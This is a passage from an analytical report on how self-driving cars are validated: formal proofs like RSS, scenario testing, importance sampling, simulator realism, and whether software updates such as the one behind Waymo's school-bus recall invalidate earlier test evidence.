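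The researchers also drove every network in each condition. The calculation and the driving tests agreed in ten of twelve cases, excluding the clear runs, where there was nothing to calculate. They agreed in all six highway cases, but the researchers had set one constant in the calculation by watching when cars left the lane on that highway. The arterial road was therefore a fairer test, and the two methods agreed in four of its six cases.

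In the other two, the network drove safely but the calculation didn't certify it. Ghalan and colleagues explain that the calculation let the fog or darkness change independently from one point to the next, and found combinations that would push the car out of its lane. No drive had included them. Supporters of proof hope for results like this, though real fog may never vary in quite that way.

With the network trained only in clear conditions, the car left its lane on every lap of the arterial road in full fog. The calculation found too large an error at 41% fog strength but an acceptable one at full strength. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the failure to the intermediate fog, but the car was driving in full fog. The calculation therefore seems to have given the right result without identifying what went wrong.

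The proofs don't cover braking, other traffic or pedestrians. The researchers also had to leave out rain, because the simulator draws it partly at random and two images can't represent it. A certified network may still drive badly, because the calculation measures only how much a condition changes the steering. One certified network used the entire 2.19-foot allowance.

### What a proof leaves out

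A proof about driving describes a simplified world, and some omissions are easy to miss. Koopman and colleagues found one in the RSS distance formula. The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car can. Suppose both cars are doing 25 m/s, the front car can brake at only 2.94 m/s² and the rear car brakes at 9.81 m/s². The formula then gives a safe gap of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of where the front car ends up. But the rear car is still accelerating during its response time, so it hits the front car before its stronger brakes take effect. It needs a gap of 1.4 metres to avoid the collision. Koopman and colleagues corrected the formula in a study that Intel, Mobileye's owner, paid for.

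That omission was mathematical and easy to fix, but assumptions about the world are more difficult. A front car can stop much faster than *B* if a boulder falls in front of it. The rear car's brakes may have overheated, or the road may be slippery because a lorry has spilled slime eels across it, as has happened. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the model, acknowledges that nobody can guarantee future safety without assuming something about how other vehicles behave.

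If engineers made the assumptions more cautious, the car might become useless. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would increase the gap in the worked example from 40.5 to 72.4 metres. Allowing for ice under the car's own tyres and good grip under the front car's would increase it to about 695 metres, which other drivers probably wouldn't tolerate on a dry summer day.

Mobileye answers that human drivers also make assumptions, and that regulators should decide which ones are reasonable. The limits could differ for dry roads, rain and snow. RSS also lets the car assume that a child hidden behind a parked car won't run out faster than some set speed, since otherwise it could hardly pass a row of parked cars. Such an assumption seems unavoidable, and stating it openly lets regulators argue about it. But if a child runs out faster than that, the car may hit the child and still have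 behaved properly under RSS's rules, so a company that wants to reduce injuries needs to do more than follow them.

Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, each with its own limits. One part might be a flat, dry highway at about 55 mph, and another a hill with patches of ice. Engineers prove the safe distance for each part and can stage its worst case on a track. The car switches between parts according to what it observes, and slows down before a bridge in near-freezing weather even if it hasn't detected ice. This makes the rules much more practical, but the guarantee holds only while the car has correctly identified which part it is in, so engineers have to test how reliably it does that.

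Perception is the most serious gap. Engineers can specify correct braking in metres per second squared, but nobody can write a complete definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, including one who is pushing a bicycle in the dark. Without that definition, engineers cannot prove that the software will recognise every pedestrian. Supporters of RSS largely accept this, which is why they rely on redundant sensors and on detectors that look only for obstacles. A proof of the driving rules would still reduce the amount of testing needed, but the failure in Tempe began in perception, which would still have to be tested.

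None of the twelve criteria that Waymo published in 2025 for approving a release is a proof of this kind. Waymo's closest equivalent to RSS is NIEON, the simulated attentive driver, which is also meant to define how well a reasonable driver would respond to other people's mistakes. But NIEON takes its speed and following distance from the Waymo car, whereas RSS sets limits on both. Waymo checks the car's speed and following distance through its predicted collision rates instead of by proof.

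## Can tests cover every foreseeable condition?

Supporters of safety by design would still test a car's perception, and Waymo relies mainly on testing throughout. Both have to choose which situations to test, because everyday driving conditions combine in far more ways than anyone can cover.

### How a scenario becomes numbers

"Another car cuts in ahead" describes countless different events, and a simulator can't run any of them until an engineer has turned it into numbers. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (October 2026), which sets out the method behind the Mcity trial, uses two numbers for a cut-in: the gap between the cars when the other driver starts to move over, and the difference in their speeds. The other car then keeps its speed and follows a fixed curve into the lane, so the two numbers determine the rest of the event.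 The paper also uses two numbers for a person crossing away from a crosswalk: how far away the person is, and how fast they walk.

To describe the cut-in with more than two numbers, an engineer might vary ten things: the bend of the road, its slope, the speed of each car, the gap, how sharply the other driver moves over, how hard that driver then brakes, the height of the sun, the rain and the grip of the tyres. With ten values for each, there are 10 billion combinations. If each takes ten seconds, one simulator running in real time would need about 3,200 years to run them all.

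| Parameters, with ten values each | Cases | Time on 25,000 simulators |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 40 seconds |
| 10 | 10 billion | 46 days |
| 15 | 1 million billion | 13,000 years |
| 20 | 100 billion billion | 1.3 billion years |

A large company could run the 46-day test of a single kind of event once, but hardly for every release. With 20 parameters, testing that one kind of event would take about 32,000 years, even with a million simulators each running a thousand times faster than real time.

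Ten values can also be too few. If the tests vary the gap from 5 to 50 metres in steps of five, they miss a fault that appears only between 11 and 14 metres. Adding even one condition can double the number of tests. When Waymo's operational design domain included light fog, Kusano and colleagues ran their entire set of more than 13,000 scenarios a second time with simulated fog.

Engineers can leave out parameters that shouldn't matter. If a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, Kusano and colleagues expect the same result whether the road has two lanes or five, so they vary other things, such as parked vehicles that block the view. They also don't repeat each scenario with every shape and type of vehicle, because that would make the set hundreds or thousands of times larger. Waymo checks separately that the sensing software recognizes different objects. These omissions are sensible,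 but each assumes that the missing detail won't change the result. Before the crash in Tempe, engineers might have assumed this about whether a pedestrian is pushing a bicycle.

### Ways of testing fewer cases

Testers can run far fewer tests if they assume that most faults need only one or two particular conditions. They then make sure that every pair of values occurs together in at least one test, such as heavy rain with a low sun, or a short gap with a steep hill. Ten parameters with ten values each have 4,500 such pairs. A single test covers 45 of them, and about 120 well-chosen tests cover them all in 20 minutes, compared with 3,200 years for testing every combination.

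The smaller set of tests can miss faults that occur only when three conditions combine. Any three of the parameters have 1,000 combinations of values, and 120 tests can include at most 120 of them. If the car fails only in one particular combination of rain, sun and gap, the tests have at most a 12% chance of including it.

Testers can instead pick cases at random, in proportion to how often they occur in traffic, as ordinary road driving does. The share of tests the car fails is a fair estimate of how often it will fail in service, which pairwise testing can't provide. But most of the tests are uneventful.

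In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) compare random testing with the more common practice of sorting situations into kinds and testing each kind. They show mathematically that neither approach is always better. An example with invented figures shows why. A team can run 10,000 tests and has sorted traffic into 100 kinds of situation. It can run 100 tests of each kind or draw all 10,000 at random from traffic. The software has one fault in a rare kind of situation and another in a common kind.

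| | Fault in a rare situation | Fault in a common situation |
|---|---|---|
| How much of traffic the situation makes up | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 |
| How often the car fails in it | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of finding the fault with 100 tests of each kind | 99% | 10% |
| Chance of finding it with 10,000 random tests | 5% | 86% |
| Failures per million situations on the road | 5 | 200 |

Testing by kind almost certainly finds the rare fault and probably misses the common one, which causes 40 times as many failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. A team can fix hundreds of these without making a product noticeably more reliable. A long list of fixed faults is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the developer also knows how often each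 one would have caused a failure. But a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of driving may still matter in a large fleet, particularly if it kills someone.

*Importance sampling* combines some advantages of both approaches. Testers make dangerous events more common than in traffic, then correct for this when they add up the results. Suppose a violent cut-in happens in one encounter out of 10,000, and testers stage it in one out of ten. It is now 1,000 times as common, so each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 staged encounters include 100 violent cut-ins, and 20 of those end in crashes, the estimated rate of such crashes is 20 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000, or one per 50,000 encounters. Testers who sampled encounters at random would need hundreds of thousands of them to see a handful of these crashes.

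The correction requires knowing how common each event is. If violent cut-ins happen in one encounter out of 1,000, ten times as often as assumed, the car is ten times as dangerous as estimated. Testers also have to guess beforehand which events are dangerous. If they make the wrong ones more common, they may learn very little about the ones that cause crashes.

Other researchers leave frequencies aside and search directly for failures. Cho and Behl gave their learning program 100 points for a collision with Baidu's Apollo software. Without a collision, it earned more points the closer it came to one. Besides creating the fog that stopped Apollo, the program learned to crash another car into Apollo. It controlled that car's speed along a fixed route, waited until Apollo was behind it, then reversed. Apollo hadn't predicted this. The result shows a real weakness, but not how much it matters,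 because it doesn't show how often drivers reverse into the car behind them at a junction.

Kusano and colleagues give a practical reason not to rely on such searches. The program adapts to the software it is testing, so each release faces different tests, and engineers can't easily tell whether a new release is better than the old one. They can make that comparison with a fixed list of tests.

### Traffic that learns to cause trouble

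Feng, Sun and colleagues combined searching with importance sampling in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023). They surrounded the car under test with simulated vehicles trained to create dangerous situations.

Such a program is hard to train because it learns from moments when its actions make a crash more or less likely, and in realistic traffic almost nothing it does affects that likelihood. Dangerous events are very rare and scattered among an enormous number of possible situations, which makes self-driving cars harder to train as well as to test. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) call this general problem the *curse of rarity*.

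According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, Feng and colleagues cut from the training data the long periods in which everyone behaves as expected and kept the moments that demand action, such as a driver running a red light. In the resulting environment, they could evaluate a car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in ordinary simulated traffic. They also tried the environment on real highway and urban tracks, where a car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove amid virtual traffic.

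If that reduction applied to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, the distance would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. But those miles would be simulated, so the result would be only as reliable as the simulation.

Part I of the *Behavioral Safety Assessment* describes how such an environment works. At each moment, the program takes every manoeuvre a nearby vehicle might make and multiplies the probability that a human driver would do it by the probability that it would lead to a crash. It adds up the results for each vehicle, then makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely for the vehicle with the highest total. The others keep driving normally. Because the program records how much more likely it made each manoeuvre, testers can work back to a realistic crash rate.

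One weakness is that the program has to estimate the chance of a crash before the car under test has reacted, so it assumes the car will respond as a human would. A situation that is easy for people but hard for the car's software may therefore look harmless and get no extra testing. It can still come up by chance, because the surrounding traffic remains random, but then the test is no faster than ordinary simulation.

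### When to stop

Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario testing offers no sound rule for deciding when a team has tested enough. Teams often measure *coverage*, such as the share of value pairs they have tested, but that figure depends on how they divide up the values. A team that varies the gap in steps of ten metres instead of five needs fewer tests to reach 100%, but that doesn't make its car safer. Even full coverage with small steps doesn't show how often the car will crash.

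They would base the decision on residual risk. A team would estimate how often each kind of situation occurs (*p*) and how often the car fails in it (*θ*), then add up the results:

*total failure rate = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₙθₙ*

In the earlier example, the two faults contribute 5 and 200 failures per million situations, or 205 in total. Testing could stop when the total was low enough. This rule is clear, but it requires accurate frequencies for rare situations, which are the hardest to measure. The frequencies also change as cities build new roads and dig up old ones. The total includes only the kinds of situations someone has listed.

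Waymo makes a more modest claim about its list. Kusano and colleagues write that their process "converges to a representative set" of conflicts that other road users might cause in a given operational design domain. Omissions should become rarer as staff add conflicts found in test drives, though Kusano and colleagues don't claim that the list will ever be complete. This is a reasonable way to build a list, but it leaves open how anyone would know that the list had converged.

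Of the 419 conflicts Waymo found before its San Francisco and Phoenix launch, 106 were missing from its list. A single measurement can't show that the list is converging. To show that, Waymo could freeze the list, drive for a while, measure the share of new conflicts that the list lacked, update it and repeat. If the share fell from 25% to 10%, then to 3% and to 1%, the results would support the claim of convergence. Kusano and colleagues don't report such a series.

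Even if the next 419 conflicts were all on the list, Waymo could say with 95% confidence only that the list omits less than 0.7% of such conflicts (3 ÷ 419). A fleet that met 10,000 conflicts a year might still encounter 70 unlisted ones.

Statisticians can also use the number of kinds of event they have seen only once to estimate how often they will see a new kind. I. J. Good developed this method from an idea of Alan Turing's. If a review of 1,000 conflicts includes 30 kinds that turned up exactly once, about 3% of future conflicts will probably be of a kind that the review didn't include. Waymo could publish that figure without revealing any of its scenarios.

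Any such figure depends on what counts as a new kind. Of Waymo's 106 omissions, 46 were vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in new ways. A reviewer who put all such vehicles in one category might have counted them as covered, which would have reduced the omissions from 25% to 14% with no new tests. For the figure to be convincing, the counting rules would have to be set before the review and preferably applied by someone outside the company. The results should also show how severe the missing conflicts were, since a list can include nearly every kind of minor collision and still omit most of the ways a car could hit a pedestrian at speed.

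Any convergence in the list of test conditions would also be temporary. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes public roads as an environment that developers can't fully specify at design time, partly because it changes. The paper concludes that some gaps in the requirements, and therefore in the tests, are inevitable. A list that had converged for San Francisco's streets in 2022 would have covered freeways poorly, and it would need regular checking even on the same streets.

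### When a pass in simulation predicts a pass on the road

Most of these methods depend on simulation, so their results are of little use if the simulated car passes where the real one would fail. Unrealistic simulated road users can cause this as easily as unrealistic simulated sensors. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives the example of one car going round a roundabout while another is about to enter. If the simulator keeps the two further apart than they would be in real traffic, it will produce too few crashes, and the car under test will look safer than it is.

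Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check of whether a simulator matches real roads, which they illustrate with invented figures. A car drives through 500 situations on real roads and has 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4%. In 2,000 comparable simulated situations it has 45, or 2.25%. The testers require 95% confidence that the two rates agree to within two percentage points, but they get only 83%. With 4,000 simulated situations and 102 near misses, confidence rises to 91%, still too low. Engineers then improve the simulator, and 2,000 new runs produce 58 near misses, or 2.9%, which is just enough to pass.

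Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the 500 real situations, so running the simulator more often can reduce it only slightly. A developer who wants to trust a simulator needs more real driving. The tolerance of two percentage points is also generous, because it is more than half of the real rate.

The check works far less well for crashes than for near misses. In 500 real situations there will probably be no crash, so a simulator that cannot produce crashes would match the observed rate perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that equal rates can come from entirely different failures. They would also need evidence that the simulator's physics is right and that its developers built it carefully. Their basic check treats missing a real danger and producing a false one as equally bad, although missing a real danger is much worse.

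When Waymo compares simulated scenarios with track runs, it requires the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track. Kusano and colleagues describe another precaution, in which Waymo gives each part of the driving software a simulated delay in processing sensor data that is longer than 95% of those measured on the road. They also ran the evaluation about ten times with the same software, and the groups' collision scores rarely changed by more than 1.5%. This shows that the simulator is consistent, but not that it is accurate. The track comparison is better evidence of accuracy, but it covers only about 70 of more than 13,000 scenarios.

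### An independent driving test

The *Behavioral Safety Assessment*, a proposal by Michigan researchers, calls for an outside body to test self-driving cars much as examiners test human drivers. A first version, from May 2025, lists the US Department of Transportation and the National Science Foundation among its funders.

The assessment has two parts. The *Behavioral Competency Test* examines particular skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. For each skill, the researchers sort the possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake and compare that braking with recordings of human drivers. They leave out cases that require almost no response and those in which nobody could avoid a crash, then sample the rest, taking more cases where the danger is greater. Each case runs three times, and the car fails the skill if it collides in any run.

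The *Driving Intelligence Test* puts the car in continuous traffic that includes road users who create hazards, and estimates how often the car crashes per mile. Zhao and colleagues find that scenario testing lacks a rule for when to stop testing, which the competency test supplies, and an estimate of risk, which the intelligence test supplies.

The stopping rule depends on the strong assumption that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. The easier the case, the wider the range of similar cases the researchers treat as covered. Once these ranges fill enough of the space of possible cases, they conclude with, say, 95% confidence that the car has the skill. In their cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure within each range to zero, so the 95% measures how much of the space they consider covered. It is valid only if similar cases have similar outcomes. Their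 own trial gives reason to doubt this, because the software got stuck at a roundabout only when another vehicle was in one particular position.

#### What the trial found

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* reports what happened when the researchers tested Autoware. They chose 14 skills for city driving in daylight and dry weather at up to 30 mph. The types of crash these skills relate to made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county in 2021. Over 783 cases, each run three times in simulation, Autoware passed six skills and failed eight. These are some of the results:

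| Situation | Runs | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 108 | 0% | Pass |
| Someone crosses at a crosswalk | 150 | 0% | Pass |
| Someone crosses away from a crosswalk | 99 | 79% | Fail |
| An oncoming vehicle strays into the car's lane | 153 | 71% | Fail |
| Another vehicle turns left across the car's path | 297 | 56% | Fail |
| The car makes an unprotected left turn | 273 | 3% | Fail |

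The two results for people on foot are a good reason to test foreseeable variations separately. The software never hit anyone at a crosswalk but hit someone in most runs without one, eight years after Uber's software failed to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A developer who treated "person crosses the road" as a single situation and tested it only at crosswalks would have approved this software.

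A pass didn't always mean good driving either. Autoware avoided every vehicle that cut in, but it overreacted in 81% of those runs. On a real road, the car behind might then have hit it.

In the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated laps of the Mcity track and had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, or one every 330 miles, compared with about one every 330,000 miles for human drivers in Michigan. In one test, the car stopped in the middle of a junction while turning left on a green light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights and expected a vehicle on the crossing road to run a red one. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation, but the researchers found it without looking inside the software. They reported the roundabout fault to Autoware's developers, who fixed it.

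These results show that the assessment can expose bad software. They are not evidence about Waymo's cars, which the researchers didn't test, and the researchers accept that Autoware may not match commercial systems. The only commercial product they tested was a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving. It faced five cases of a dummy vehicle turning across its path and five of a dummy child crossing the road, and it stopped or slowed enough to pass all ten. If those had been random cases from a wider set, ten passes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

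The simulation also did not test perception, which limits the results. The researchers gave Autoware the exact position of every other road user. This makes the 79% figure more striking, but it also means that a car could pass and still be unable to detect pedestrians at night. The researchers say future versions could add simulated sensor data.

The other limit is that the researchers adjusted how often the simulated human drivers made mistakes, such as failing to notice a nearby vehicle, until the mix of crashes resembled the real one, as Part I explains. These drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, almost exactly the real rate of 3.00. The researchers present this match as evidence of realism, but it is much weaker evidence after such tuning. Data from another city, which they hadn't used for the adjustments, would be a better check.

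### What UN and EU rules require

A manufacturer in Europe needs official approval before it can sell or run automated cars, whereas American manufacturers certify their own. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examines two of the main sets of rules that preceded the UN's June 2026 rules for driverless systems. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves but may hand control back to a driver, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers cars that need no driver within their operational design domain.

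Both regulations set technical requirements, such as speeds and rates of braking, for particular situations. More generally, they require the car to be free of unreasonable risk, which they define as a greater overall risk than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Regulation 157 also refers to collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Both regulations allow for some residual risk.

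Nolte and colleagues describe the general standard as a level of risk, not a percentage of scenarios that a manufacturer must test. This avoids rewarding companies for high coverage of a badly chosen list. However, an authority that receives results from thousands of passed scenarios must still judge whether the list includes what the manufacturer should have foreseen, and whether the car would crash less often than a careful driver. It can use the results to compare crash rates only if the manufacturer also shows how common the tested situations are on the roads where the car will drive.

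## Does a change to the car void its earlier tests?

A test result describes the version of the car that was tested. Developers keep changing the software, and sometimes the sensors, the vehicle or the roads it drives on. Critics and developers disagree about how much of the old evidence still counts after a change. Waymo's cars have recently driven past stopped school buses and into freeway construction zones, and these two problems help to judge between the two sides.

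### One version at a time

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye took the strict view that test miles are evidence only about the version of the car that drove them, so a developer who changes the planning software must start counting again. The formula for a drive without deaths supports this view because it assumes that the car doesn't change.

In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. A fleet driving twice that much, four million miles a week, would need about 69 weeks to cover the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated it would take to show that a car is no deadlier than a human driver. On the strict view, a single version has to drive all of those miles. The next table shows how little a developer can claim, at 95% confidence, about a version that drives without a death until it is replaced.

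| Time between versions | Miles on each version | Highest death rate still compatible with the record, per 100 million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4 million | 75 | 69 times |
| 4 weeks | 16 million | 19 | 17 times |
| 11 weeks | 44 million | 6.8 | 6 times |
| 26 weeks | 104 million | 2.9 | 2.6 times |
| 69 weeks | 275 million | 1.09 | equal |

Waymo's software releases of 20 August and 5 November 2025, both relevant to the school-bus case, were 11 weeks apart. A fleet updated that often would never drive 275 million miles on one version, however many years it ran, unless it had six times as many cars. Without the extra cars, it would take 144 years to reach Mobileye's own target of 30 billion miles.

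A developer that instead froze its software for 69 weeks would find faults during that time, and would have to either leave them in cars that carry passengers or fix them and discard the miles already counted. Few people would want a company to keep a known fault on the road to protect its statistics. The strict view is therefore hard for developers to follow, though it may still be right about what the miles prove.

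### How a small change spreads

If engineers could show that a change affected only one kind of situation, the old results for everything else would still be valid. They can sometimes show this in conventional software, where the rule for passing delivery trucks, for example, may be a separate piece of code that nothing else uses. A trained neural network has no such separate rule, because its behaviour comes from a very large number of *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and each weight can affect many situations.

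A toy example with three weights shows what can go wrong. When a vehicle has stopped ahead, the software adds up a score and drives round the vehicle if the score reaches 1. Flashing lights add 0.6, and large size and a position at the kerb add 0.3 each. Engineers find that the car gets stuck behind delivery trucks with their hazard lights off, so they retrain the software on examples of them. The training raises the weights for size and position from 0.3 to 0.5.

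| Stopped vehicle | Score before | Score after | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck at the kerb, no lights | 0.6 | 1.0 | The car now drives round it, as intended. |
| Truck at the kerb, hazard lights on | 1.2 | 1.6 | None. The car drives round it. |
| School bus in the lane, red lights flashing | 0.9 | 1.1 | The car used to wait and now drives past. |

The retraining included no school buses, and a test with delivery trucks would show only an improvement. Before the change, the car's decision to wait for the bus was a narrow one, but nobody would have noticed this from its perfect record with buses. Real networks are far larger, and engineers can take precautions, such as keeping school buses among the training examples, but they have to know which examples to keep.

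A change can also cause trouble in software that nobody has touched, because one component's output is another's input. Suppose engineers make the prediction software quicker to report that a stationary vehicle is about to move. The planning software hasn't changed, but it now receives this report in situations where it never did before. It may respond in a way that no earlier test triggered.

### Regression tests, replay and staged rollout

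Developers reply that they have much more evidence about a new version than the miles it has driven. They rerun the old tests, and if the new version behaves as well as the old one in thousands of situations, they have good reason to think that most of what they knew about the old version still holds.

Engineers need to compare the two releases test by test, because the total score can hide new failures. If a release fails 200 of 13,000 tests and its successor fails 190, the successor may have fixed 50 failures and introduced 40. Engineers then need to look into each new failure. Some will be harmless, as when Waymo found that extra simulated collisions with pedestrians came from a release that braked earlier and harder. Others will show that the change made the car worse, which is what the regression test is meant to find.

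A fixed list of tests lets engineers compare releases, but it becomes less useful the more they use it. If they adjust each release until it passes the same 13,000 tests, they will gradually build software that suits those tests. They can guard against this by saving some tests for the end. Outsiders can't tell whether Waymo does this.

Replaying old drives also tests the software in situations that nobody thought to stage. Engineers can run the new software on last year's recordings and look only at the moments when it would have acted differently from the old software. If that happens in one mile per thousand, ten million recorded miles leave them 10,000 miles to examine. The recording is reliable until the new software does something the recorded car didn't, which is enough to show that the car would set off when it should have stayed still.

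A staged rollout can catch some of the remaining faults, but it is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. A fault that appears on average once in a million miles has only a 10% chance of appearing in the first 100,000 miles and a 63% chance in the first million. The company also has to monitor the cars closely, because people may not complain when a car misbehaves without hitting anything.

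### When old miles still count

None of these methods gives a figure for how much of the old mileage carries over. Statistics can supply one, if engineers accept certain assumptions. Suppose that a fleet has used several versions, with death rates λ₁, λ₂ and so on up to λₖ for the latest, and has driven n₁, n₂ … nₖ miles on them. The probability that it has no deaths at all is:

*P(no deaths) = e^−(λ₁n₁ + λ₂n₂ + … + λₖnₖ)*

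If the latest version is at least as safe as every earlier one, replacing each earlier rate with λₖ cannot increase the sum. The probability is therefore at most e^(−λₖN), where N is the total mileage, which is the same formula as for a single version. Under that assumption, 275 million death-free miles count in full for the latest version, even if it drove only the last four million.

The result depends almost entirely on this assumption, and the miles driven are a weak test of it. A version five times as deadly as a human driver would cause an average of 0.87 deaths in the 16 million miles the fleet drives in four weeks, so it has a 42% chance of causing none in that time. Its miles would then be added to the total like any others.

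In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-Better One* (2020), Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues combine the old system's record with the assessor's confidence that the new system is better. They make pessimistic assumptions about everything the assessor hasn't specified.

Each change to the car can reduce the confidence that earlier tests provide. Suppose engineers are 95% confident that the old version is safe enough and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the 5% and 10% of doubt don't overlap, so the engineers can be only 85% confident that the new version is safe enough. Repeated updates lower the figure further. If engineers are 99% confident that each monthly update makes the car no worse, the worst case is 95 − 12 = 83% after a year and 35% after five years. New miles restore some confidence, but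 each version drives only a few of them.

If engineers can't show that the new version is as safe as the old one, they may still be able to show that it is at most twice as dangerous. The old version then has to be twice as safe as required, which takes 550 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. Using this safety margin is a more realistic way to carry evidence over, because engineers only have to show a limit on how much risk the change could add. They could probably justify such a limit for a small map correction. For a retrained prediction network, they would need to explain why the change could not have introduced a serious fault, which is hard to do for software that nobody can fully verify.

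Test miles driven with an old version prove nothing by themselves about a new one. They can still be useful evidence, but how useful depends on what the change affected.

### What each kind of change disturbs

Software is only one of the things that change, and different changes put different parts of the evidence in doubt.

| Change | Evidence it puts in doubt | Evidence that mostly survives | Tests it calls for |
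|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Any behaviour that depends on the new code, including in components that nobody edited | Tests of brakes, steering and sensor hardware | The full regression test, replay and a staged rollout |
| Sensors | Everything about what the car can detect, and recordings from the old sensors | The scenario list, and planning tests that give the software exact positions | New recordings, in bad weather and darkness too |
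| Vehicle | Stopping distance, turning circle and blind spots | Most tests of how the software predicts other road users | Braking and swerving on a track, then adjustment of the simulator |
| City | How often each situation occurs, and whether the list includes local habits and signs | Skills in situations that both cities share | A comparison of the two cities, new scenarios and drives with a safety driver |
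| Road type | Crash rates, and much of the scenario list | Basic detection and control, at the speeds already tested | A new list for the new road, with tests at its speeds |

Waymo applies its twelve approval criteria to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles. That is a sensible policy, but the public can't see how many tests Waymo reruns for each kind of change or how much of the earlier mileage it still counts.

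In California, a manufacturer must send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) an amended application and wait for its approval before making certain changes, such as expanding into new areas, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). A company that carries paying passengers must also send the Commission a revised passenger safety plan if a change would materially affect the existing one.

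Waymo went through both steps for a larger area of Northern and Southern California and for a new vehicle, the Ojai. The DMV approved them on 21 November 2025, and the Commission approved them on 14 August 2026. The Commission reviews matters such as how passengers find their car and get help, and leaves road safety to the DMV. San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars might block its trolley tracks, as they had blocked streets during a power cut in San Francisco. Commission staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review.

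Software releases are the most common change to the car, and they get no federal review in advance. The company decides for itself whether a release is ready, and NHTSA learns of a defect when the company reports it or when incidents attract attention.

### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and wait until the bus stops signaling. Waymo's cars began to break this rule after a software change, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

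The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up public buses, school buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes judged that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way. The old feature then moved the car past the flashing lights or extended stop arm, which it had never done before the release.

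Supporters of the strict view warn about this kind of fault. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but those miles couldn't show how the old feature would respond to predictions that didn't exist yet. They were still useful evidence about much else. Waymo reported that the fault led to no collisions and that the cars could still detect and avoid people while driving past the bus.

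Waymo installed the release in most of its fleet in mid-September. Its monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. In October, engineers investigated the growing number of such events and found the cause. On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a correction before the next regular release. It validated this *hotfix* and installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. On 10 December it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles.

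Monitoring worked here in that Waymo found the fault and wrote a correction. But the fleet drove with the fault for eight weeks after the first known event, which is about 16 million miles at two million a week. Waymo knows of 12 citations for the behaviour from 25 September to 14 November, or very roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a staged rollout with a first stage of 100,000 miles would have had about an 8% chance of producing a citation in that stage. Many events draw no citation, so the real chance of seeing the fault was higher, but a staged rollout can still miss a fault this rare.

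It is harder to say why the tests before the release missed it. The car would have passed any scenario that ended once it had stopped for the bus, because the fault came afterwards. The date may also have mattered, since engineers who test a release for late August presumably do much of their driving during the school holidays, when few school buses run. Replays of drives from the previous spring could have filled that gap, because a car that set off too early would have immediately departed from the recording. Waymo hasn't published what its tests contained, so nobody outside the company can say whether they lacked the scenario, ended it too early or failed to reproduce the fault.

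#### After the fix

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported in December that Waymo considered its recent updates sufficient. The company declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. By then, Austin's school district had counted 19 incidents. The Robot Report quotes a letter in which district officials say that five of these happened after Waymo had assured them that software updates would solve the problem.

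On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's response that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

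Cars that had received a validated fix therefore went on passing school buses. This is serious evidence against the view that retesting makes a changed car trustworthy. But it doesn't show that the fix had no effect, because the periods before and after it differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, and NHTSA's query came almost a year later. Suppose NHTSA had counted 15 incidents before the fix and 25 after it. The rate would still have fallen from 1.7 a week to as little as 0.5. The real rates can't be calculated because the total is hidden, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

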